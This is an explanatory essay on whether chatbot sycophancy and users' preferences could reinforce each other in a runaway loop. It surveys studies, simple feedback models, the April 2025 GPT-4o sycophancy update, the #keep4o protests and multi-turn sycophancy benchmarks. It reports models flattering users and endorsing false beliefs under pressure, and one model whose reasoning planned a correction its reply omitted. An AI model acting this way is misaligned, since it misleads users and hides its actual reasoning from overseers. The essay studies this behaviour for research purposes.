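People seem to pick up the way chatbots write. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a study in which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of talks, podcasts and other speech from before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that people had begun to use words and phrases that AI overuses. The article gives "delve", "realm" and "meticulous" as examples.

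A person who starts saying "delve" has changed their behaviour, but may have no opinion about whether a chatbot should say it. In Lande's terms, this is like hens growing longer tails without coming to prefer them in males. The change could still affect future models if developers train them on what people say and write, but the trait would then return to the model as text, without anyone selecting for it.

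Writing is harder to interpret than speech because a chatbot may have produced it. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) notes that an abstract in ChatGPT's style may come from an author who used the model elsewhere and picked up its habits. Word counts can't distinguish such an abstract from one the model wrote. Speech can have the same problem, since a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot drafted.

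In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) show how much of a change in writing can come directly from the tool. They gave three commercial models student essays from 2021, with a human expert's comments, and asked for revisions. The models changed the essays' meaning substantially, even when told to correct only the grammar. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

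In another experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users, who were also significantly more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. So the chatbot changed what they wrote, but they didn't seem to like the change. However, people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the 27 heavy users may already have differed from the others. Each person also wrote only one essay, so we don't know whether they would have come to like the style more or less with repeated use.

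### Words that people drop

People sometimes move away from a model's style. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several other words associated with ChatGPT became much less common in scientific abstracts soon after researchers pointed them out in early 2024. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept becoming more common.

Geng and Trotta think some authors adapted, for example by choosing among the model's outputs or editing them. Newer models may also have used "delve" less. If authors dropped the word themselves, they may have disliked it, or they may have wanted to avoid looking as if a chatbot had written their paper. In the second case, they would select against the word even though their taste for it hadn't changed.

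The words that survive seem to be the ones that attract less notice. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) examined the full texts of papers and found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the AI-associated words it tracked. One explanation it offers is that the word may be more acceptable in academic writing. Readers can also come to dislike whole constructions. The title of a paper on the rise of antithesis in language-processing research, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), expresses this dislike, but it doesn't show how many readers share it.

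This kind of backlash could stop a trait from running away, but only if people recognise the trait. Most people can learn to spot "delve", but it may be much harder to notice that a model is agreeing with you too readily, because you probably think you are right. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants used "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic model as for the other one. Flattery might therefore survive as "significant" did, while its most obvious forms, such as opening every reply with praise for the question, decline as "delve" did.

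### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how the same people rate a fixed set of answers before and after long use of a model. Without such a study, we can't estimate $\Psi$ for any chatbot trait, or even tell whether it is positive.

The experiment would not be very different from the trials that researchers have already run. Suppose they assign half the participants to a model that agrees with 40% of their mistaken statements and half to a model that agrees with 60%. Before and after a month of use, everyone rates the same set of answers, which range from blunt to fawning, and the researchers work out each person's favourite level of agreement. If the average favourite rises by one point in the first group and by five in the second, then

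$$\Psi = \frac{5 - 1}{60 - 40} = 0.2$$

Comparing the two groups removes anything that affects everyone, such as boredom with the study or news stories about flattering chatbots. A value of 0.2 would mean that tastes move towards the models people use, but it would be far too small for a runaway among people with a favourite level.

If people always prefer the more flattering answer, the researchers would have to measure how strongly they prefer it. Suppose both groups choose the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time before the month. If the group with the more agreeable model chooses it 70% of the time afterwards and the other group stays at 60%, exposure has strengthened the preference. When people always prefer the more flattering answer, even a fairly small effect might be enough for a runaway.

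What the researchers told the participants would also matter. In an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis, described in Communications of the ACM, people divided money with a partner. Those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even though this cost them money, because they wanted to teach it to be fair. People who think their ratings will shape the next chatbot might likewise give flattery lower ratings even though they enjoy it.

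A cheaper first step would be to reuse PRISM, which already contains more than 68,000 ratings that people gave in 2023. Researchers could ask returning participants to rate some of the same answers again without seeing their old scores. The study would have no randomly assigned comparison group, and people now judge old models against much better ones. But researchers could check whether ratings of the more flattering answers had risen most among the people whose use of models had grown most.

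## What happens in models where tastes and AI change each other?

Mathematical models can show how strongly chatbots would have to change people's tastes to cause a runaway, even without a measurement of the actual effect. In the published models, the feedback between tastes and AI tends to end with an AI that produces only one kind of output, or with users who are all sure of the same belief. Neither outcome requires a trait to grow without limit.

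### A model with two equations

A minimal model of the loop needs only two quantities. (The one below is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published model.) Let $s$ be how much a chatbot flatters its users, where zero means not at all, and let $u$ be how strongly users' ratings favour more flattery. In each round of training and use, they change by

$$\Delta s = g\,(u - ks), \qquad \Delta u = bs - c\,(u - u_0)$$

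In the first equation, $g$ is the speed of training, $u$ is the reward for a little more flattery, and $ks$ is the penalty for it, such as lower accuracy scores. The penalty grows as the chatbot flatters more. In the second equation, exposure strengthens users' taste for flattery by $bs$. Users also drift back at rate $c$ towards their own standard, $u_0$, the taste they would have without the chatbot.

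Both quantities come to rest when $u = ks$ and $bs = c(u - u_0)$. Solving for the taste gives

$$u = \frac{u_0}{1 - b/(kc)}$$

This resting point exists only if $b$ is less than $kc$, because one extra unit of flattery, if it lasts, eventually strengthens the taste by $b/c$ and raises the cost by $k$. If $b/c$ is larger than $k$, taste and trait keep growing. This runaway is similar to the one in Lande's model, which happens if $B/G$ is larger than $1/\omega^2$.

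The table uses $k = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$ and $g = 0.4$, so runaway requires $b$ to exceed 0.1. The chatbot starts with no flattery, and users start at their own standard, $u_0 = 1$.

| $b$ | Taste after 5 rounds | Flattery after 5 | Flattery after 20 | Flattery after 50 | Final taste | Final flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2 | 4 |
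| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 127 | No limit | No limit |

With $b = 0.05$, the users' taste and the flattery both double and then stop changing. With $b = 0.2$, both eventually grow by about 8% a round. Training faster doesn't change which of these happens. Doubling $g$ to 0.8 raises the growth rate from 8% to 11%, but the threshold for $b$ is still 0.1.

The amounts of flattery are similar in all three cases at first, as the tails are in Lande's model. The tastes are easier to distinguish, because after five rounds the taste has grown by more than half in the runaway case but by only about an eighth in the middle case. So a few repeated measurements of users' tastes would probably be more useful than the same number of measurements of the model.

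### How this differs from Lande's model

In Lande's model, the preference changes only while the trait does, but in the two-equation model the taste responds to the amount of flattery even when that amount is constant. If developers froze the chatbot at $s = 4$ while users' taste was still 1, then with $b = 0.05$ the taste would keep rising until it reached 2.

The two-equation model is therefore similar to Fisher's process but not identical. Bailey and Moore's model is closer to Lande's, because their coefficient $\Psi$ multiplies the change in the trait. An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of exposure by having people use the same flattering AI for several months. If their taste were still rising long after the AI last changed, the two-equation model would fit better.

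The difference also affects how long a mistake lasts. A population pushed along Lande's line of equilibria stays at its new position, but the two-equation model has a single resting point. If a faulty update made a chatbot extremely flattering for a month, and $b$ was below the threshold, users and chatbot would eventually return to where they would have been without the update.

### Training on what users pick

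Published models of the loop usually track the whole range of an AI's outputs instead of one average. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from how people use image generators such as Midjourney. Midjourney offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains the images users enlarged, so a developer who trains on it also trains on their preferences without collecting any ratings.

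Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes are fixed. If $p_t(x)$ is the share of output $x$ in round $t$, $r(x)$ is how much users like it, and users choose from many candidates, the next model produces

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\, e^{r(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ keeps the shares adding up to 1. This is Shapira and colleagues' formula for preference training with $\kappa = 1$. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as one round with $\kappa = t$. People who do nothing but click on their favourite image can therefore have as strong an effect, over enough rounds, as developers who push hard for reward.

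If we treat $e^{r}$ as the trait, the Price equation shows that its average rises in each round by its variance divided by $Z$. The average therefore rises faster when the outputs differ more in how much people like them. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends when this variance reaches zero and the model produces only the outputs that users liked best among those the first model could make. So an AI can lose nearly all its variety even if its users' tastes never change.

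### Adding a taste that changes

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* adds the effect of the AI on its users. Each output has a list of features, $\varphi(x)$, such as how much an image looks like a plane or a cat. The users' taste, $w$, is a list of the same length, and the reward for an output is how well the two lists match, from −1 to 1. In each round,

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,\frac{p_t(x)\, e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{Z_t}$$

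$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

A share $\eta$ of the training data consists of outputs that users picked, and the rest is reference data, which comes from outside the loop. The number $\tau$ is how sharply users choose. At $\tau = 5$, they prefer an output with a reward of 1 to one with a reward of 0 about 99% of the time. In the second equation, $\bar\varphi$ stands for the average features of the new model's outputs, and the taste moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards them. (The researchers write $\beta$ for $a$.)

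Users in this model come to like whatever is common. Unlike Nakahashi's choosers, who have a favourite level of the trait, they always favour the output that best matches their taste, so even a slight preference gives the same outputs an advantage in every round.

Suppose an AI writes stories with happy or sad endings, 60% of them happy, and users start with no preference between the two. The AI is trained only on stories that users picked. If their taste never changed, the share of happy endings would stay at 60%. Now suppose their taste changes slowly, with $a = 0.01$ and $\tau = 5$. In the equations, users come to like the more common ending, and happy endings rise to 72% of stories after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. By then users choose a happy ending over a sad one only about 62% of the time. If the AI had started with 60% sad endings, sad endings would have taken over instead.

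This is lock-in, and in the example the trait and the taste drive each other. It also requires no minimum effect of exposure, because nothing penalizes the AI for writing happy endings. This corresponds to $k = 0$ in the two-equation model, where any positive $b$ is large enough. But the process ends when every story has a happy ending. The equations only describe changes in the proportions of outputs that the AI can already produce, so they can't describe endings that become happier than any the AI wrote before. Kirkpatrick's model of mate choice has the same limit.

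The researchers prove that when $\eta = 1$, any single output can be an end state in which the AI produces nothing else and users' taste matches it. They also prove that the system reaches such a state if it starts close enough to it and no other output has the same features. With ten clearly distinct kinds of image, the proof applies only if more than 87% of the AI's images are already of the winning kind. The story example suggests that lock-in can also happen from much further away, but the proof doesn't cover such cases.

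### The image experiment

The researchers tested their equations on an image model and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users picked 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. The simulated users had $\tau = 5$ and $a = 0.01$ and started out liking only planes. After 20 rounds, planes had risen from about 10% of the model's images to over 95%. When the users started out liking cats, cats came to dominate instead. The results were similar for GPT-2, a small, old language model that generated news stories. After ten rounds, more than 90% of its stories were about sport.

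These results would be easy to mistake for a demonstration of coevolution. The users were equations, so the experiment can't tell us whether people's tastes move towards what they see. Even the simulated tastes had almost no part in the outcome. They began entirely on planes and couldn't become any stronger. In the first round only about a tenth of the images showed planes, so the users' taste moved slightly away from planes. It also moved slowly. At 0.01 a round, a taste can cover at most

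$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of the distance to a new position in 20 rounds.

The researchers attribute the change in the images to the share of user-picked data, not to changes in taste. When they raised $a$ to 0.3, planes took over more slowly because users first acquired some liking for everything else. The main experiment therefore shows fixed-taste amplification, which Ferbach and colleagues' model already predicts. A better test would start with indifferent users and a model that produces slightly more planes than anything else. If planes still took over, only changing tastes or training errors could explain it.

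The number of rounds isn't a reliable guide to speed either. With these settings, the equation for $p_{t+1}$ predicts that the share of planes would rise from 10% to about 94% in one round. In each of three runs, a second image model reached only 58–59% after ten rounds. The equation assumes that the model reproduces its training data perfectly, but real models don't. The way users picked images may also have slowed the rise. If users could pick each image only once, the 1,000 or so planes among the first 10,000 images could make up at most a fifth of the 5,000 images picked.

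### How much reference data is enough?

Reference data plays a part similar to natural selection on tails, because it pulls the outputs back however much users like them. If there is enough of it, the system has just one end state, and both the AI and its users reach it wherever they start. The researchers prove this for

$$\eta\,\big[\,2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}) + 4\tau e^{4\tau}\,\big] < 1$$

At $\tau = 5$, this limit allows about one user-picked item in every ten billion, so a training set of 5,000 images could not include even one. Even at $\tau = 1$, the limit is below 0.3%. The researchers describe their constants as worst-case, and their experiment used $\eta = 0.1$, about a billion times the proven limit. The ten classes stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred planes or cats.

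The experiment shows that plenty of reference data keeps the images varied, but it doesn't confirm that users' tastes converge. The variety is unsurprising, because 90% of the training data was spread evenly over ten classes. A perfectly trained model would therefore produce between 9% and 19% of each class regardless of what users picked. Twenty rounds were too few for the two groups of users to reach a common taste, and their tastes ended more than 80% as far apart as at the start.

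The story example gives a better idea of the real threshold. Suppose half the reference stories have happy endings, and users' taste has had time to match what the AI produces. If happy endings get slightly ahead, one round of picking multiplies their lead by $1 + \tau/2$, and mixing in the reference stories multiplies it by $\eta$. The even split is stable only if

$$\eta\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{2}\right) < 1$$

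At $\tau = 5$, user-picked stories can make up at most about 29% of the training data. If they make up half, the AI settles at using whichever ending was ahead in about 73% of its stories. The rate of taste change, $a$, affects how long the AI takes to settle but not where it settles.

The image experiment had a similar pattern between the extremes. When users picked half the training data, planes levelled off at around 50% of the images. When users picked a fifth, planes stayed below 50%, and every other class kept a share above 8%.

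Both the content and the amount of reference data matter. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and they assigned every class a price to reflect how hard its photographs might be to find. Reference data split equally among all ten classes left all four protected classes below 8% when it made up half the training set, but met the target when it made up four-fifths. A tailored set, with 97% of its images from the protected classes, met the target at only a third of the training set and cost about a third less than the equal mix at four-fifths. The method was less reliable with GPT-2, where the protected class reached 14% against a target of 15%.

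Something similar could keep a chatbot giving some blunt answers even if users rarely picked them. But someone has to decide which answers to protect, and the researchers acknowledge that the same method could remove content as easily as preserve it. Their equations also treat all users as having the same taste. If a small group of users did most of the picking, the AI would learn that group's tastes, and other users' tastes might then shift to match the AI.

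### Loops in belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a similar loop in beliefs instead of tastes. In the model, users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user gathers some evidence and also consults an AI whose answer is based on what all the users believe. Users treat this answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions, so they become more confident than they should be. The AI's later answers reflect this excess confidence and spread it to everyone else.

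Let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy. If there are $N - 1$ users, the group locks in to a false value when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. Below the threshold, the users eventually find the truth. The condition resembles the one in the two-equation model, where $b > kc$ means that $1/k$ times $b/c$ is more than 1. In both cases, we multiply the strength of the two directions of influence, and the loop feeds on itself if the product is above 1. (It would be wrong to conclude that a chatbot with a hundred million users must be far above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each individual opinion less weight as the group gets larger.)

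But in this model, only confidence grows without limit. Early evidence largely determines the belief itself, and later evidence barely moves it because everyone is already so sure. The theorem also doesn't determine how wrong the users will be, and they could become completely certain of a number that is very nearly correct.

Qiu and colleagues got a more extreme result in a simulation with language models. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano different opinions on a controversial topic, taken from a Reddit debating forum, and had each copy repeatedly consult an "authority" that could see everyone's opinions. On each of four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Averaging opinions would not cause this shift, so something else pushed the group toward the extreme.

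The language model may have caused the shift. Every simulated person and the authority ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, so if the model leaned slightly to one side, each consultation could have moved the group a little further that way. The simulated users in PRISM-X also made errors, which is another reason not to assume that people would behave like these agents.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models, held through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If new model versions learn from users and then make users more alike, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could test.

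The other results are mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these topics fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

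A drop in variety after an update also doesn't show that the update had learned from users. A new version might be better at certain tasks, so people would bring it more of those tasks and their messages would become more alike. The companies could test this by giving two similar groups of users different updates, one trained on recent conversations and the other trained without them. Even a real loss of variety in what people write about wouldn't show that the kind of answers they like had changed.

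### When only the reward model changes

A loop can also go wrong when users' tastes don't change. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) assumes that people's real preferences stay fixed. To correct the reward model's mistakes, developers regularly retrain it on answers from the latest version of the chatbot. But the chatbot has been trained to give answers that the reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on them can reinforce the errors, so that poor answers keep earning high rewards. They call this "alignment collapse". In their small-scale tests, it was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

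In this loop, the reward model takes the place of the hen. A trait and a preference for it change each other, but the preference is the developers' estimate of users' taste, not the taste itself. If each of a company's reward models scored flattery higher than the last, someone comparing them might wrongly conclude that users had come to like flattery more.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. Standard training treats the reward model as if it would never change. A chatbot that took its own influence into account would instead maximise

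$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \text{steering}(x, y)$$

The steering term measures how the chatbot's rewards would change overall if the reward model also learned from this answer. Suppose the reward model gives a flattering answer 8 points, but people would give it only 5. Retraining the reward model on people's ratings will lower the answer's score, and probably the scores of similar answers. With the steering term, the chatbot's training takes that future drop into account immediately, so the flattering answer counts for less than 8 points. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximate version of the term to ordinary training. They report that it prevented collapse in controlled simulations and in training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

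The correction works only if people still give the answer 5 points. If months of flattery have raised their rating to 8, the reward model's original score of 8, which was too high at first, now matches their tastes, so retraining has no error to correct.

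## Has sycophancy behaved like a runaway?

Sycophancy in chatbots that people use has not clearly behaved like a runaway. User feedback has probably made at least one model more sycophantic, and users' protests have influenced later models. But nobody has shown that using a sycophantic chatbot makes people like sycophancy more, and the available sycophancy scores do not rise steadily with each generation of models.

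### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI says it tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them was the new reward for thumbs-up clicks.

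The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy before launch. Users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

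The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it also measured thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to win clicks through flattery would therefore do well in the test. In effect, users' approval selected for flattery twice, during training and again when OpenAI decided what to release.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the sycophantic version for no more than five days.

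OpenAI's accounts do not show how much the thumbs-up clicks contributed, because they do not compare the update with a version trained without them. There is, however, evidence from elsewhere on how people rate agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human preferences. In each, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the difference was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points and was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

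The leaning was much stronger on some topics. When a user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the answer they like better, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values in five countries. Chatbot Arena is probably closer to ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks than Community Alignment is, so those clicks plausibly rewarded misplaced agreement, at least on personal questions.

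### Why the update doesn't show a change in taste

The clicks that helped train the update came from people who had used earlier versions of ChatGPT. If five days of flattery changed anyone's taste, the change came too late to influence the update. It couldn't have influenced the replacement model either, because OpenAI went back to a version it had trained before the update. The episode is good evidence that ratings can change a model, but it ended before any change in users' tastes could affect the training of another model.

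The reaction to the update may even suggest that people grow tired of flattery. OpenAI says in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This would fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which ratings of the friendlier models fell over four weeks. But the reaction would also fit a fixed taste. Perhaps most people have a favourite level of flattery and the update overshot it, or perhaps the complaints came from people who had always disliked flattery while everyone else kept clicking thumbs-up. OpenAI's accounts don't include the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

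OpenAI may still have such data. People in the A/B test had used the sycophantic version for longer than everyone else, but after the rollback both groups were using the same older model. If OpenAI had assigned people to the test at random, it could have checked whether the test group gave that older model lower ratings than other users did. A difference that lasted for weeks would have been some of the first real evidence that exposure to a sycophantic chatbot changes what people like, while one that faded in a day or two would more likely have been a reaction to the contrast between the two versions.

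### The protests over GPT-4o

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is a better place to look for changed tastes, because people had used that model for much longer. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 was less sycophantic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two models in ChatGPT's interface and reports that GPT-5 pushed back more, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

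Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which one user wrote that GPT-4o's warmth had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. The protests resumed in January 2026, when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reports that during a live interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

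If long use of a flattering model makes people like flattery more, we would expect them to object when a company replaces it with a blunter one. But they might object for other reasons too.

Some users have become attached to a particular model. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it. About 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. The posts about style and quality come closest to describing a taste for certain answers, but they include praise for the model's understanding of context as well as its empathy.

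In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, while 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Someone who had only come to like flattery should be happy with any model that flatters equally well, but this user might reject a new model however warm it was. The equivalent among peafowl would be a hen that stays with one male whatever the length of his tail. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also draws on research into AI companions to interpret the protest as grief over a lost attachment.

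Habit could also explain part of the reaction. Some people had spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o, and losing it disrupted their routines. Others thought GPT-5 was worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collects Japanese and English comments on the change, includes one person's complaint that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that users complained first that ChatGPT was too affirming and later that it was too cold. This could have happened without anyone's taste changing. People may dislike any change to a model they are used to, most people's favourite level of warmth may lie between the two versions, or one group of users may have complained in April and a different group in August.

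Some of the anger was about the decision itself. Lai found claims about rights in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced", but in only about 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such strong language, so the 52% figure is very uncertain. Still, people who resent losing a choice may demand it back even if they would not have used it much.

### How many people wanted GPT-4o back?

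The protesters were a small share of ChatGPT's users. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and those Lai studied came from 381. OpenAI (2026) says that by late January, 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. If a year or more with GPT-4o had made most people much fonder of its style, we might expect more of them to have gone back to it.

But the 0.1% probably understates how many people liked the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves, and most people tend to stay with the default. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 is half a million people.

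The larger problem is that nobody measured the protesters' tastes before they used GPT-4o. They may have always enjoyed warm, agreeable answers and grown attached to the first model that gave them enough. Researchers could show former GPT-4o users unlabelled answers from several newer models, some more flattering than others, and compare their choices with those of similar people who had used a blunter chatbot. If the former GPT-4o users preferred the flattering answers by a wider margin, attachment to one model couldn't easily explain it. But the two groups might have differed from the start, so only a study that began before people used the model could show that it had changed their tastes.

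### Did the protests influence later models?

Whatever caused the protests, they influenced later models. OpenAI says that feedback from the paying users who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI worked on the models' personality and let users choose styles such as "Friendly" or adjust warmth and enthusiasm. In January 2026, according to its *Model release notes*, it also changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality more conversational.

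This is good evidence that users' tastes can enter later models, as the third claim of the loop requires. They can do so without anyone clicking thumbs-up, since OpenAI's staff can respond to complaints directly. But we don't know whether the tastes that entered the models had changed. OpenAI also describes the result as warmer and more conversational, which isn't the same as sycophantic. A model can be friendly and still tell a user that she is wrong, although Kirk and colleagues found that making their model friendlier also made it more sycophantic.

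Complaints, like thumbs-up clicks, give some users far more influence than others. If the only users who complain are those who have always loved warmth, the company hears more demand for warmth than it did the year before, even though nobody's taste has changed.

### Sycophancy across model generations

If sycophancy were running away, we would expect it to increase with each generation of models, and by a larger amount each time. Keough (2026) made the most direct comparison in *The Granularity Gap*, giving 350 prompts to eight of Google's Gemini models from three generations and scoring the answers for sycophancy from 1 to 5. The average sycophancy score of the Flash models, which belong to the same product line, rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.71 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.53 in Gemini 3.0.

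The correlation between how sycophantic an answer was and how untruthful it was rose in newer models, from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50. This doesn't mean that sycophantic answers became more common.

These results are fairly weak. Keough scored the answers with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the eight models he tested and received the lowest sycophancy score. He checked its scoring against five people, but he was one of them and three were family members. The scores also depended heavily on the models' instructions. A short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than the 0.74-point increase from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 without it. A company can therefore make a chatbot much more or less sycophantic without retraining it, as OpenAI tried to do on that Sunday night in April.

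In the available comparison of ChatGPT models, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but even a single model's score may not be stable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* repeated an earlier test of both models through OpenAI's API about two months after the first results. GPT-4o behaved much as before, while GPT-5's results reversed completely. If one model can change that much in two months, a modest difference between two generations is weak evidence of a trend.

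The length of a test matters too. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who keeps arguing for a mistaken belief for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained the correct mechanism and held its position for several turns, but agreed with the user on the twelfth. In its written reasoning, the model called agreement a lie and planned a correction, but the reply didn't include it.

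The table shows how often four commercial models had endorsed the false belief after 5, 10 and 25 turns.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The model did not give the correct position in its first answer on 2% to 8% of the questions counted in these figures, and Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the results. Even so, recent models clearly still give way under pressure. The test can't show a trend, because Tang and colleagues did not run it on the same companies' older models. But it does show that comparing a five-turn test of an old model with a 25-turn test of a new one would make sycophancy appear to have risen sharply even if nothing had changed.

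Researchers could solve this by running the same test on old and new models, but that isn't always possible. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the latest version of GPT-4o from its developer interface in February 2026 and had not released a fixed copy of it. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024, before the sycophantic update. Outside researchers therefore can't run today's tests on the version of GPT-4o that people protested to keep.

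A steady rise in sycophancy would not be enough to show a runaway, because training can increase sycophancy without any change in taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded values they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness. They compared these with copies whose judge rewarded the opposite values. The first group agreed inappropriately more often than the second, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The judge's criteria stayed the same throughout, and no person rated anything.

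A fall in sycophancy wouldn't rule out changing tastes either. After the April rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. In the previous section's two-equation model, this is like raising $k$, the penalty for flattery. A company that raises $k$ fast enough can make its chatbot less flattering even while users' taste for flattery, $u$, is growing. If the company needed ever stronger penalties to hold sycophancy at the same level, that would suggest a growing taste, but only the company could see this.

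### What memory and personalisation add

Memory could create a loop between one user and her chatbot without any retraining. Many assistants keep a short profile of the user, or look up her earlier conversations, and place this text before her next question. Suppose a woman responds warmly whenever the chatbot takes her side in quarrels with her sister. The chatbot's memory then records that she values support, so the chatbot takes her side more readily. If this makes her like such support more, her later conversations could strengthen the record.

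Such a loop could be much faster than one that depends on the release of a new model. It would also be more sensitive to each person. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a change in one user's taste has almost no effect on the training of the next model, but it could change that user's own profile a lot.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one part of this process by giving 14 models 3,298 generated messages from invented users, each designed to elicit agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

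Earlier conversations had a smaller effect. A long conversation full of personal details raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. An equally long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered it slightly. When the researchers put the technical conversation between the profile and the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points above its usual level.

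OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. These results suggest that the effect may be fairly general. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, and a real assistant's memory may be incomplete or partly wrong, which could make the effect smaller.

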